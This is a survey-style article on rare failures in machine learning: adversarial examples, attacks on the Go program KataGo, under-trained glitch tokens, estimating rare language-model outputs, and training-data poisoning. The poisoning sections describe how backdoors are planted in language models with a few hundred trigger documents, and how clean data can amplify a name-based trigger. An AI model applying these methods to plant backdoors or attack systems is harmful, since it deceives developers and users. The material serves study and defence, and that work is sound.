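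The models in those studies are several generations old, so the factor of three should not be used as an estimate for 2026 systems. Comparing different languages also did not isolate the effect of frequency, because languages differ in script, grammar and similarity to English. To apply a control like Wu and colleagues', researchers could train otherwise identical models with different amounts of text and safety data in one language, then measure both refusals and the usefulness of harmful answers in that language.

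## Why can an attacker find errors that almost never occur by chance?

Random testing measures how probable a system's errors are, but an attacker's success depends on how far the nearest error is from the input they start with. When each input consists of thousands of numbers, almost every input can be very close to an error, even if errors are too rare to turn up in millions of random tests.

### Improbable but close

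Szegedy and colleagues saw this contrast in 2013 in networks that read handwritten digits. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, deliberate changes of about 0.058 per pixel made one small network misread every digit. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 made it misread only 5% of digits. They suggested that adversarial examples might be spread among ordinary images as rational numbers are among the real numbers. A real number picked at random is practically certain to be irrational, yet there are always rational numbers arbitrarily close to it.

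*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) illustrates the analogy with a classifier that labels numbers as positive or negative and gets every rational number wrong. The classifier would pass any random test, and an arbitrarily small change to the input would fool it. But the analogy doesn't explain why a network would learn such a strange rule from training.

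### One direction among thousands

In high dimensions, an ordinary rule can have the same weakness. Suppose an input consists of 3,072 independent numbers, as many as in a CIFAR-10 image, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical input then has a length of about $\sqrt{3072}\approx 55.4$. Suppose also that the classifier is wrong whenever a weighted sum $w\cdot x$ exceeds 4.75, where the weight vector $w$ has length 1. This sum also follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the classifier errs on about one input in a million.

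A typical input has a sum near 0. To cause an error, an attacker moves the input by 4.75 in the direction $w$, which is 9% of the input's length. If all the weights have the same magnitude, this changes each number by only 0.086 standard deviations. A random change of the same length spreads over all 3,072 directions and typically moves the sum by only 0.086, so knowing $w$ lets the attacker move the sum about 55 times as far.

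No other arrangement of the errors would keep them further from typical inputs. If errors have probability $\mu$, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that the share of inputs within a distance $r$ of an error is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+r\big)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is again the share of a standard bell curve below $t$. Setting $r=-\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ makes this share one half. A flat boundary reaches the limit exactly, and any other shape puts errors at least as close.

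| Error rate | At least half of inputs have an error within | As a share of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 4.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 6.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.75 | 8.6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 6.00 | 10.8% |

Cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold, from 1% to one in a million, only doubles the distance. An error rate of 30% gives a distance of 0.52, which is consistent with the low robust accuracy of tail classes.

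The result applies to every classifier that makes some errors, but it assumes that inputs follow a bell curve in every direction and that the limit on the attacker's changes is measured in straight-line distance.

### A network with no errors in 20 million tests

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) describes a task where the correct answer is known for every input. A network has to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions a point lies on, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, a network made no errors on 20 million new ones. A gradient search still found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

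The search never left the sphere, so these adversarial examples lie on the data manifold, and no test for unnatural inputs could detect them. "Adversarial Spheres" also proves a version of the isoperimetric limit for spheres, and networks of very different designs came close to that limit.

A simpler network shows where such errors come from. Up to a rotation of the inputs, it places a point on the inner sphere if

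$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i x_i^2<1$$

and it is perfect only if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2\approx0.59$ and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 values were outside this range. Random inputs spread their length over all 500 terms, so values that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker can concentrate the length on the terms that are wrong. For example, if one $\alpha_i$ is 1.2, the point on the inner sphere that lies along that axis gets a total of 1.2, so the network places it on the outer sphere.

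Ordinary training did little to prevent such errors. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network from values that produced no errors, further training lowered the average loss but pushed many values out of the error-free range, and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. Greater confidence on typical points lowers the average loss even if it creates errors on points that almost never occur. When the network was trained on new points at every step instead of a fixed set of a million, it learned a perfect solution.

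### From random noise to images

Images don't lie on spheres, but adding random noise to an image creates data that does follow a bell curve. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this to test the account on real classifiers. If noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ makes a classifier misread a share $\mu$ of the copies of an image, and the boundary is flat, the nearest error lies at a distance of

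$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

With $\sigma=0.1$ and a 1% error rate, the nearest error is 0.23 away from a CIFAR-10 image. The noisy copies used to measure that error rate are typically 5.54 away from the image, more than 20 times as far.

For most test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a gradient search found errors at roughly the predicted distance. In one ImageNet example, adding noise to a picture of a panda caused the model to label it "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. When any wrong class counted, the search found an error at 0.024, so an estimate that assumes a flat boundary with one class can greatly overstate the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

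The isoperimetric inequality also applies to the noisy copies. For any classifier, at least half of them must be no farther from an error than the distance given by the formula. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made the classifier more robust to attacks on noisy images, mainly by reducing its errors on those images. Ford and colleagues also tested several published defences that had only disrupted the attacker's search, and none had improved accuracy on noisy images. Measuring this accuracy is therefore an easy way to check a new defence.

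### Does geometry make errors in natural images unavoidable?

The theorem covers noisy copies of an image but not the original photographs. Natural images vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others, so errors could lie much further away. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set containing 1% of the images at an average distance of 6.59 from the rest. Their trained network had an error rate of 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away.

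Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) made a similar measurement for limits on the change to each pixel in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. They looked for a set of about 5% of CIFAR-10 images with as few other images as possible near it. Adding every image within 8/255 of their best set increased its share only to 6.3%. A classifier that was wrong on exactly the original set would therefore have a robust accuracy of 93.7% against changes of up to 8/255. At 4/255 it would be 94.3%, compared with 79% for the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison.

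Geometry alone therefore doesn't force classifiers to be as fragile as they are. But it may be impossible to train the better classifier, because the errors in the calculation are chosen without regard to what a network could learn. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also argues that the calculation gives an unrealistic limit because it ignores the images' labels.

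*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have most of its probability in a tiny part of the input space. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, found that real image classes do occupy such small regions, and increasingly so at higher resolution. A well-known theorem shows that adversarial examples are inevitable if classes are spread out widely enough. However, under the group's measurements, the theorem's lower bound on the share of vulnerable images is negative, so it does not guarantee that any of these images are vulnerable.

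Yet attacks became easier as resolution rose. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on the same pictures at four sizes. In one typical case, a network classifying photographs of vegetable seeds, the average squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90% of images fell by a factor of 4.4 between 64 and 400 pixels a side. If the total distance had stayed fixed, as in the bell-curve example, the factor would have been 39. Vulnerability therefore does depend on dimension, but much less than in that example, and the researchers leave open whether this dependence comes from the data or from the design of the networks.

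### Go positions that self-play seldom reached

An attacker can also exploit situations that were rare in a system's training, without making small changes to an input. The best documented case involves KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and those games rarely produced large groups of stones in a closed ring.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network to predict its moves, but had no access to its parameters and could play only legal moves. Its first successful strategy made KataGo pass too early. A hand-written rule stopped that strategy in all 1,000 test games, so the group trained another attacker against the patched program.

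The new attacker lured KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at a superhuman setting. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before the capture. The attacker was a poor Go player in general and lost to human amateurs.

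More search helped KataGo only a little. When it examined 10 million continuations per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. A Go expert in the research group learned the attack from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without computer assistance.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of self-play games from ring positions, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a per cent. The original attacker soon stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others by training new attackers. In the table, "search" is the number of continuations the defender examined per move.

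| Defended program | New attack | Search | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer instead of convolutional network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing. A transformer network had the same weakness with rings, although KataGo's developer had suggested that the problem might lie in convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points on the board. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that the cause is self-play itself. A program that only plays its equal may never explore strategies that look bad to both sides.

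Scarce training examples plausibly caused the original weakness, since adding examples stopped the original attack. But scarcity can't be the whole explanation. In the nine-round defence, the defender played 18% of its training games against attackers, so rings were no longer rare. What it learned about one kind of ring did not carry over to another, and it still lost to new variants that people find no harder to handle than the old ones.

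### Words missing from training

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Developers build the vocabulary before they train the model, often from different text, so some tokens appear rarely or never in the training data.

The model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. Training adjusts the embedding to suit the contexts in which the token appears, so a token that never appears in training keeps an essentially meaningless embedding. According to *GlitchMiner* (2024), such embeddings are often unusually small or oddly placed, and the resulting output is repetitive, nonsensical or unrelated to the prompt. The best-known token of this kind is "SolidGoldMagikarp".

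*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents a method for finding under-trained tokens automatically. The method examines the vocabulary, checks the model's parameters for values that suggest under-training, and then prompts the model to confirm the candidates. It found such tokens in many different models. A random sample of ordinary text would almost never contain one, but anyone who knows the token can paste it into a prompt. Once developers know about a token, they can block or remove it, which is much easier than correcting a Go program's errors on every possible ring of stones.

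### How little a clean test record proves

Suppose a system passes $n$ independent random tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were $p$, the probability of such a record would be

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}$$

If a model fails on a random input with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. So $n$ tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. In the sphere experiment, 10 million random tests on the inner sphere produced no errors, which put the error rate there below about 3 in 10 million, but the adversarial search still found errors.

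For rare but serious failures, the rule requires a very large number of tests. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that an automated vehicle would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Dividing 3 by the American rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, gives this figure.

The rule also assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the tests. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting its weaknesses.

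### Making failures common on purpose

Importance sampling shortens the process by testing on a distribution $q$ in which failures are common, then correcting for the change. If $p(x)$ is the probability density of an input in real use, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[x_i\text{ fails}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where the test inputs $x_i$ come from $q$, and the bracket is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A failure that is a thousand times as common in the tests as in real use counts for a thousandth.

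If a measurement follows a standard bell curve and causes a failure above 4.75, failures happen once in a million cases. Estimating that rate to within about 10% takes 100 million ordinary samples. If the tester instead draws samples from a bell curve centred at 4.75, half of them fail, and after reweighting, about 540 samples give the same precision.

Researchers can find rare errors in self-driving cars by running simulations in which other vehicles cut in or brake hard more often than real ones do. Feng and colleagues trained simulated traffic to create such situations in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023).

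Using so few samples depends on knowing roughly where the failures are. Suppose measurements below −4.75 also cause failures, so that the true rate is two in a million. Samples centred at +4.75 will almost never include these failures, so the estimate will be half the true rate. The results would not reveal the mistake, because the 540 samples are consistent with one another.

### Estimating rare outputs of language models

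The same difficulty arises with language models, which might produce a dangerous output once in a billion requests. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) studies a simple version of the problem, which is to estimate how often a model ranks a particular token as the most likely next one when given random texts from a known source. Importance sampling needs actual inputs that produce the token, so it tends to fail when those inputs are hard to find. Adversarial training fails to find them in the same cases.

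The paper therefore proposes a method that needs no example of the rare output. On ordinary inputs, it records the model's internal activations just before the final layer and splits each into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. It then pairs every part with every remainder and counts how many pairs would produce the token. Ten thousand inputs give 100 million pairs, so the method can estimate the probability of an output that none of the inputs produced.

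Pairing the two parts freely assumes that they are independent. The method first rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that this is a weaker condition than independence and that the estimate can be biased. If a number $a$ is drawn from a bell curve centred at 0, then $a$ and $a^2$ are uncorrelated, even though $a$ determines $a^2$. Free pairing would produce impossible combinations, such as a large $a$ with a small $a^2$. The paper works with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where ordinary sampling is impractical.

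*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) examines the probability that a given request produces the unwanted behaviour. This probability varies between requests, and the highest value tends to rise as a model receives more requests. Suppose the worst of 1,000 requests has a probability of one in 10 million, and the worst of 10,000 has a probability of one in a million. If the pattern continues, the worst of 100,000 will have a probability of one in 100,000. The paper fits extreme-value distributions, which describe such maximums, and uses them to forecast the risk when many more people use the model.

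Such a forecast holds only if future requests resemble the ones in the test. That assumption may be reasonable for ordinary users, and a developer can keep updating the forecast while the model is in use. But a user trying to cause the behaviour will write requests from a different distribution, possibly one designed after the forecast was made.

### Failures without a frequency

Developers can also search directly for inputs that make a system fail, as *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* notes. The search may find a failure quickly, but it doesn't measure how often that failure would occur by chance. Importance sampling can correct for its choice of inputs by dividing by the known density $q$ from which it drew them. A gradient search moves step by step towards an error and has no such density, so it can't be corrected in this way.

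The sphere experiments illustrate why finding an error by search doesn't show how common errors are. For the simple network trained on a million points, Gilmer and colleagues estimated an error rate of about $10^{-20}$, although one figure caption gives $10^{-11}$. At the lower rate, a million random tests per second would produce an average of one error every three million years or so, yet a search still found errors. An error found at a given distance may belong to a large region that random tests would soon hit or to a tiny one that they would almost never hit.

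When someone is attacking a system, the effort needed to find a failure is more informative than how often the failure occurs. Tseng and colleagues measure that effort as the computation needed to train a successful attacker. They tested a version of KataGo that had been through nine rounds of attack and defence. A new attacker trained with under 5% of the defender's training computation won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 continuations per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Beating the deeper search took more computation, but the final attacker from the nine rounds could still do it with about 26% of the defender's computation.

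## What can an attacker do through rare examples in the training data?

An attacker who can slip examples into the training data can plant an error instead of searching the finished system for one. This is easiest where genuine examples are scarce, because a few false examples can outnumber them while accuracy on an ordinary test set hardly changes.

### Outvoting a small group

Suppose a training set has 50,000 examples, 50 of which belong to a rare group, and the classifier gives each new member of the group the most common label among the group's training examples. An attacker can change the label that new members receive by adding 51 examples of the group with the same wrong label, about 0.1% of the data. Doing the same to a group of 5,000 would require about a hundred times as many. If accuracy on the rare group then falls from 100% to zero, overall accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points,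 which is less than the usual difference between two training runs of the same network.

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into an impossibility theorem. The theorem covers data made up of $k$ separate groups and classifiers that decide each group's label from that group's examples alone. With $n$ training examples, the smallest group has at most $n/k$ of them. By adding that many false examples, an attacker can reduce the probability that training still returns the original classifier to less than one half. This is because a group with 50 honest "cat" labels and 50 false "dog" labels looks exactly like one with 50 honest "dog" labels and 50 false "cat" labels, so no such classifier can get both right.

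Real networks also learn from examples outside the group, so they are harder to corrupt than the theorem suggests. The researchers divided CIFAR-10 images into 100 clusters of similar pictures, then attacked one cluster at a time by adding as many mislabelled images as it already contained. In a large pretrained network, accuracy on the five worst-hit clusters fell by an average of 62 percentage points, while accuracy on everything else fell by about 1.3. Fewer than 150 mislabelled images lowered accuracy on the worst-hit cluster by 74 points.

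These are the five worst results out of 100, so they show what an attacker who can choose the target might achieve, not the effect on a typical group. When the attacker formed the clusters with a different network from the victim's, the average loss for the worst five was only about 16 points. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) also found that vulnerability differed widely between groups, even with stronger attacks.

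### Backdoors on unusual inputs

In federated learning, many devices train copies of a model on their own data and send the changes to a server, which averages them. The server never receives the data, so it cannot check the labels. Earlier attempts to plant backdoors by poisoning data on a few devices had failed because the poisoned updates were averaged with so many normal ones.

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) got around this by choosing inputs that honest devices rarely have. One backdoor made a CIFAR-10 classifier label Southwest Airlines planes "truck". CIFAR-10 contains no pictures of these planes, so honest updates did little to correct the error and the standard test set could not reveal it. Another backdoor made a digit classifier mistake sevens from old Swedish church records for ones. These attacks worked on images and text when 0.5% to 1% of the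 devices were malicious.

The group also gave some honest devices correctly labelled copies of the unusual examples. The attack became weaker in all five tasks as honest devices held a larger share of these examples, which is direct evidence that a lack of contradicting examples had made the attack easy. But the attack was still fairly strong when honest devices held half of them.

Wang and colleagues also proved a link between backdoors and adversarial examples. Suppose that changes of size at most $\varepsilon$ would push each of $m$ unusual inputs to the attacker's chosen label. Then there is a change to one layer's weights, of size at most

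$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{m}}{\rho}$$

that gives all $m$ inputs those labels without any change to them, and leaves the answers on the ordinary examples as they were. Here $\rho$ measures how distinct the examples are inside that layer. A network that small perturbations can fool therefore has a backdoored version close by. However, the proof requires the layer to have at least as many units as there are examples, which is unrealistic for large data sets. It also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that poisoned data would lead training to them.

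### A near-constant number of documents

Language models learn from text collected across the web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of this text, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more of it.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The other half, which had 600 million or 2 billion parameters, trained on half or double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and the researchers ran every combination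 three times. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The backdoor worked if a model produced gibberish after the trigger but wrote normally without it.

The backdoor worked at every model size when the attacker used 250 documents, but it did not work with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the percentage had determined success, the attacker would have needed about 20 times as many documents for the largest model as for the smallest. An attacker who needed to supply 0.1% of the largest model's training text would have had to write about 600 times as much text as the 250 documents contained.

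The most likely reason is that the trigger is rare in absolute terms. Clean documents don't contain it, so adding more of them doesn't contradict what the model learns about it. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution.

The same pattern appeared in two smaller experiments. One resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German. The other fine-tuned chat models to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. In the second experiment, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

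Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours, and a backdoor that makes a model carry out a complicated harmful task might need more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the original training survive later safety training. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The evidence that percentages are a poor measure of the danger is much stronger than the evidence for any particular number of documents.

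### When clean data brings out a backdoor

Clean data can also make poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A fresh copy fine-tuned on the combined lists answered 72% of prompts from "Michael" in German, and none from anybody else.

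Longer training doesn't explain the effect, because training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German. Removing the names eliminated the effect. The table shows how often the planted behaviour appeared when the trigger was present, in this experiment and three others.

| Training data | Behaviour | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
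| Obsolete bird names | Writes like a 19th-century person | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that game a test | Gives misaligned answers to other questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digits with a white patch, labelled "7" | Reads other patched digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The last row comes from a small image classifier, so the effect is not limited to language models. The poison-only classifier had already learned to classify the poisoned digits, 0 to 4, as 7 when they had the patch. The clean data made the backdoor spread to unpoisoned digits.

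Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. Training favours the explanation that needs the smallest change to the model, which is the task. Clean lists without the name rule out that explanation. If there are $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

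$$\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

where $q$ is 1 if the clean task matches the poisoned one and 0 if it is unrelated. The constants $a$ and $c$ express how strongly training resists blaming the task and the trigger. With the group's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned lists give 3% on their own and 76% with 100,000 matching clean lists. Unrelated clean data leaves the figure at 3%. In the experiment, replacing the clean lists with general instructions did indeed reduce the rate to zero.

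This doesn't contradict the near-constant number. Souly and colleagues always mixed poison with clean text, and their poisoned documents contained ordinary writing before the trigger, so there was probably already plenty of contrast. Clarke and colleagues studied only small models, mostly with a light form of fine-tuning. Even so, their results undermine a natural safety check: training a model on a suspicious batch of data by itself to see whether anything goes wrong.

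### Why learners need single examples

Removing unusual examples before training, as a defence against these attacks, can also remove the legitimate rare examples that a model needs to be accurate on rare cases.

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why a learner may need to memorise rare examples. Suppose the data consists of many small subpopulations, such as kinds of bird photographed from particular angles, and the learner can label members of a subpopulation correctly only after seeing an example from it. In a long-tailed data set of $n$ examples, many subpopulations appear exactly once. Some of these make up about $1/n$ of all inputs, so memorising their single example helps with future inputs. Others are so rare that they will almost never appear again. The learner cannot distinguish the two kinds from one example each, so it has to memorise both to benefit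 from the useful ones.

He proved that the cost of not doing so is at least

$$\tau_1\times(\text{number of single examples that the learner gets wrong})$$

where $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared once in the training set. As an example, he takes 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, with the $i$-th most common subpopulation having a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. With ten classes, a learner that ignores these examples still guesses a tenth of them correctly. Its error rate rises by about $0.9\times0.17\times0.47$, or 7 percentage points, from a best possible 15%.

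A mislabelled example can be worth memorising if the learner has no other information about its subpopulation and labels are usually right. A learner can memorise a poisoned example for the same reason.

The theory assumes that a learner can infer little about one subpopulation from another, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that such proofs may not carry over to typical data sets. Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on images in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained thousands of networks on random subsets of the data, then compared how often networks trained with and without a given image classified it correctly. A large difference meant that the networks trained on the image had memorised it.

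About 32% of ImageNet's training images passed the threshold for memorisation. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The difference is modest, partly because the memorised group also includes mislabelled and useless images.

A more selective test on CIFAR-100 gave a clearer result. At most 1,015 of the 50,000 training images were both memorised and strongly helpful for particular test images. Removing these 2% lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the loss was on 888 test images, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. Most of those test images depended on a single training image. Some of the pairs of training and test images were near-duplicates, which exaggerates the benefit, but more than 80% had weaker links that usually reflected a visible similarity rather than a shared source.

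*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

### What screening removes

In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the harm done by screening training data. They compared EPIc, a defence that repeatedly discards training examples whose effect on the model resembles that of no other example, with a version that could not discard examples from the smallest groups. They used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which few water birds appear on land, and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which few men are blond. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group the model classifies least accurately.

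| Data and attack | Worst group, small groups protected | Worst group, normal screening | All inputs, small groups protected | All inputs, normal screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0% | 55.8% | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| Waterbirds, attack on a subpopulation | 59.1% | 55.3% | 94.6% | 94.2% |
| Waterbirds, attack on chosen images | 50.2% | 43.5% | 95.8% | 94.6% |
| CelebA, backdoor | 54.8% | 40.5% | 93.9% | 94.0% |

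The loss on CelebA is large, but anyone who looked only at average accuracy would miss it. The Waterbirds losses are less certain because each figure is the average of three runs that often differed by several points.

Corrections that help small groups can also strengthen poisoned examples. Just Train Twice trains one network, then gives extra weight to the examples that network got wrong. On CelebA, it picked out 97% of the blond men but also 99.9% of the poisoned images. The backdoor then worked 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers excluded the poison from the extra weighting. Reweighting and oversampling by class strengthen every example with a rare class's label, so they carry a similar risk if the poison has that label. Combining EPIc with a method for small groups did not solve this, because any setting strict enough to stop the attack also removed too many minority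 examples.

Other defences have similar drawbacks. In one of Jagielski and colleagues' tests on face photographs, a defence found all of the poison but discarded 26% of the training set, and the attacked group's accuracy loss shrank only from 22 to 19 points. In federated learning, a rule called Krum accepts the update that lies closest to the others. Wang and colleagues gave ten honest devices correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes, and Krum never selected an update from any of those devices. Krum could even help an attacker who kept the malicious update close to the rest.

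*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) found the same bias in a filter meant to protect privacy, which removed minority examples more often than majority ones. Without the filter, the trained model leaked far more about a minority example than a majority one (a measured 1.145 against 0.043, where zero means no leakage). A filter that targets memorised examples will therefore tend to target minority examples.

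### Screening without losing the tail

Some filters are less biased. *Picket* (2020), a filter for tabular data, kept nearly equal shares of clean examples from majority and minority groups, with a gap under 5 percentage points for most attributes tested. However, its "minority" combined all the less common values of an attribute, up to almost 20% of the data, which is a much easier case than a group with a handful of examples.

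*Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) looks for abnormal examples within each subgroup of each class, so that an example doesn't count as suspicious just because its group is small. It uses clean validation data to check whether removing the suspicious examples improves both accuracy and fairness. This is the most direct answer to the dilemma, but it requires subgroup labels and trustworthy data about the subgroups. It also cannot work for Feldman's single examples, because a group of one has no other members to compare it with.

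For known groups, collecting more verified examples is probably the best defence. It improves ordinary accuracy and raises the number of false examples an attacker needs, without discarding any data. But it doesn't help against a trigger that the attacker invents, since defenders don't know which examples to collect. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify where data came from, such as templates and tags, before mixing sources, but they have not tested this.

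### Shifting a detector's idea of normal

An anomaly detector learns from data that its owner assumes to be normal, and it often has to retrain because normal behaviour changes. An attacker can exploit this by feeding it slightly unusual inputs until a later attack no longer stands out. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied such poisoning in a network intrusion detector that learned the main patterns of variation in normal traffic and flagged departures from them. The paper's defence used robust statistics, which limit the influence of extreme data points.

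The number of inputs an attacker needs depends on whether the detector discards old ones. Suppose a simpler detector stores $n$ recent inputs, computes their average and raises an alarm for anything farther than $r$ from that centre. An attacker submits inputs just inside the limit, always on the same side. If each one replaces a typical stored input, the centre moves by $r/n$. With $n=10{,}000$, moving it by $5r$ takes 50,000 inputs. If the detector instead keeps every input, each new one moves the centre less, and the same shift takes about $n(e^{5}-1)$, or 1.5 million. Discarding old inputs lets the detector adapt faster to legitimate changes, but it also means an attacker needs only about one-thirtieth as many inputs to mislead it.

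These figures assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. If only a share $\nu$ comes from the attacker, honest inputs keep pulling the centre back, and it settles at a distance of about

$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\,r$$

from its proper place. With 5% of the traffic, that is $0.05r$, however long the attack lasts. With 50%, it is $r$. The formula assumes that the detector goes on accepting honest inputs, and a large shift would make many of them raise alarms. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) treats both the attacker's share of traffic and the tolerable false-positive rate as realistic limits on an attack, and its later version derives bounds on the damage under each.

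An operator can enforce such limits by capping how much any one source contributes to retraining and by stopping the retraining if false alarms jump. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a Purdue University dissertation, estimates how many poisoned inputs it takes to mislead several common detectors, which would help an operator decide how strict to make the limits. An operator can also compare each retrained detector with one trained on old, verified data, but that data goes out of date for the same reason that detectors need retraining. No recent published account seems to establish which safeguards operators use in 2026.
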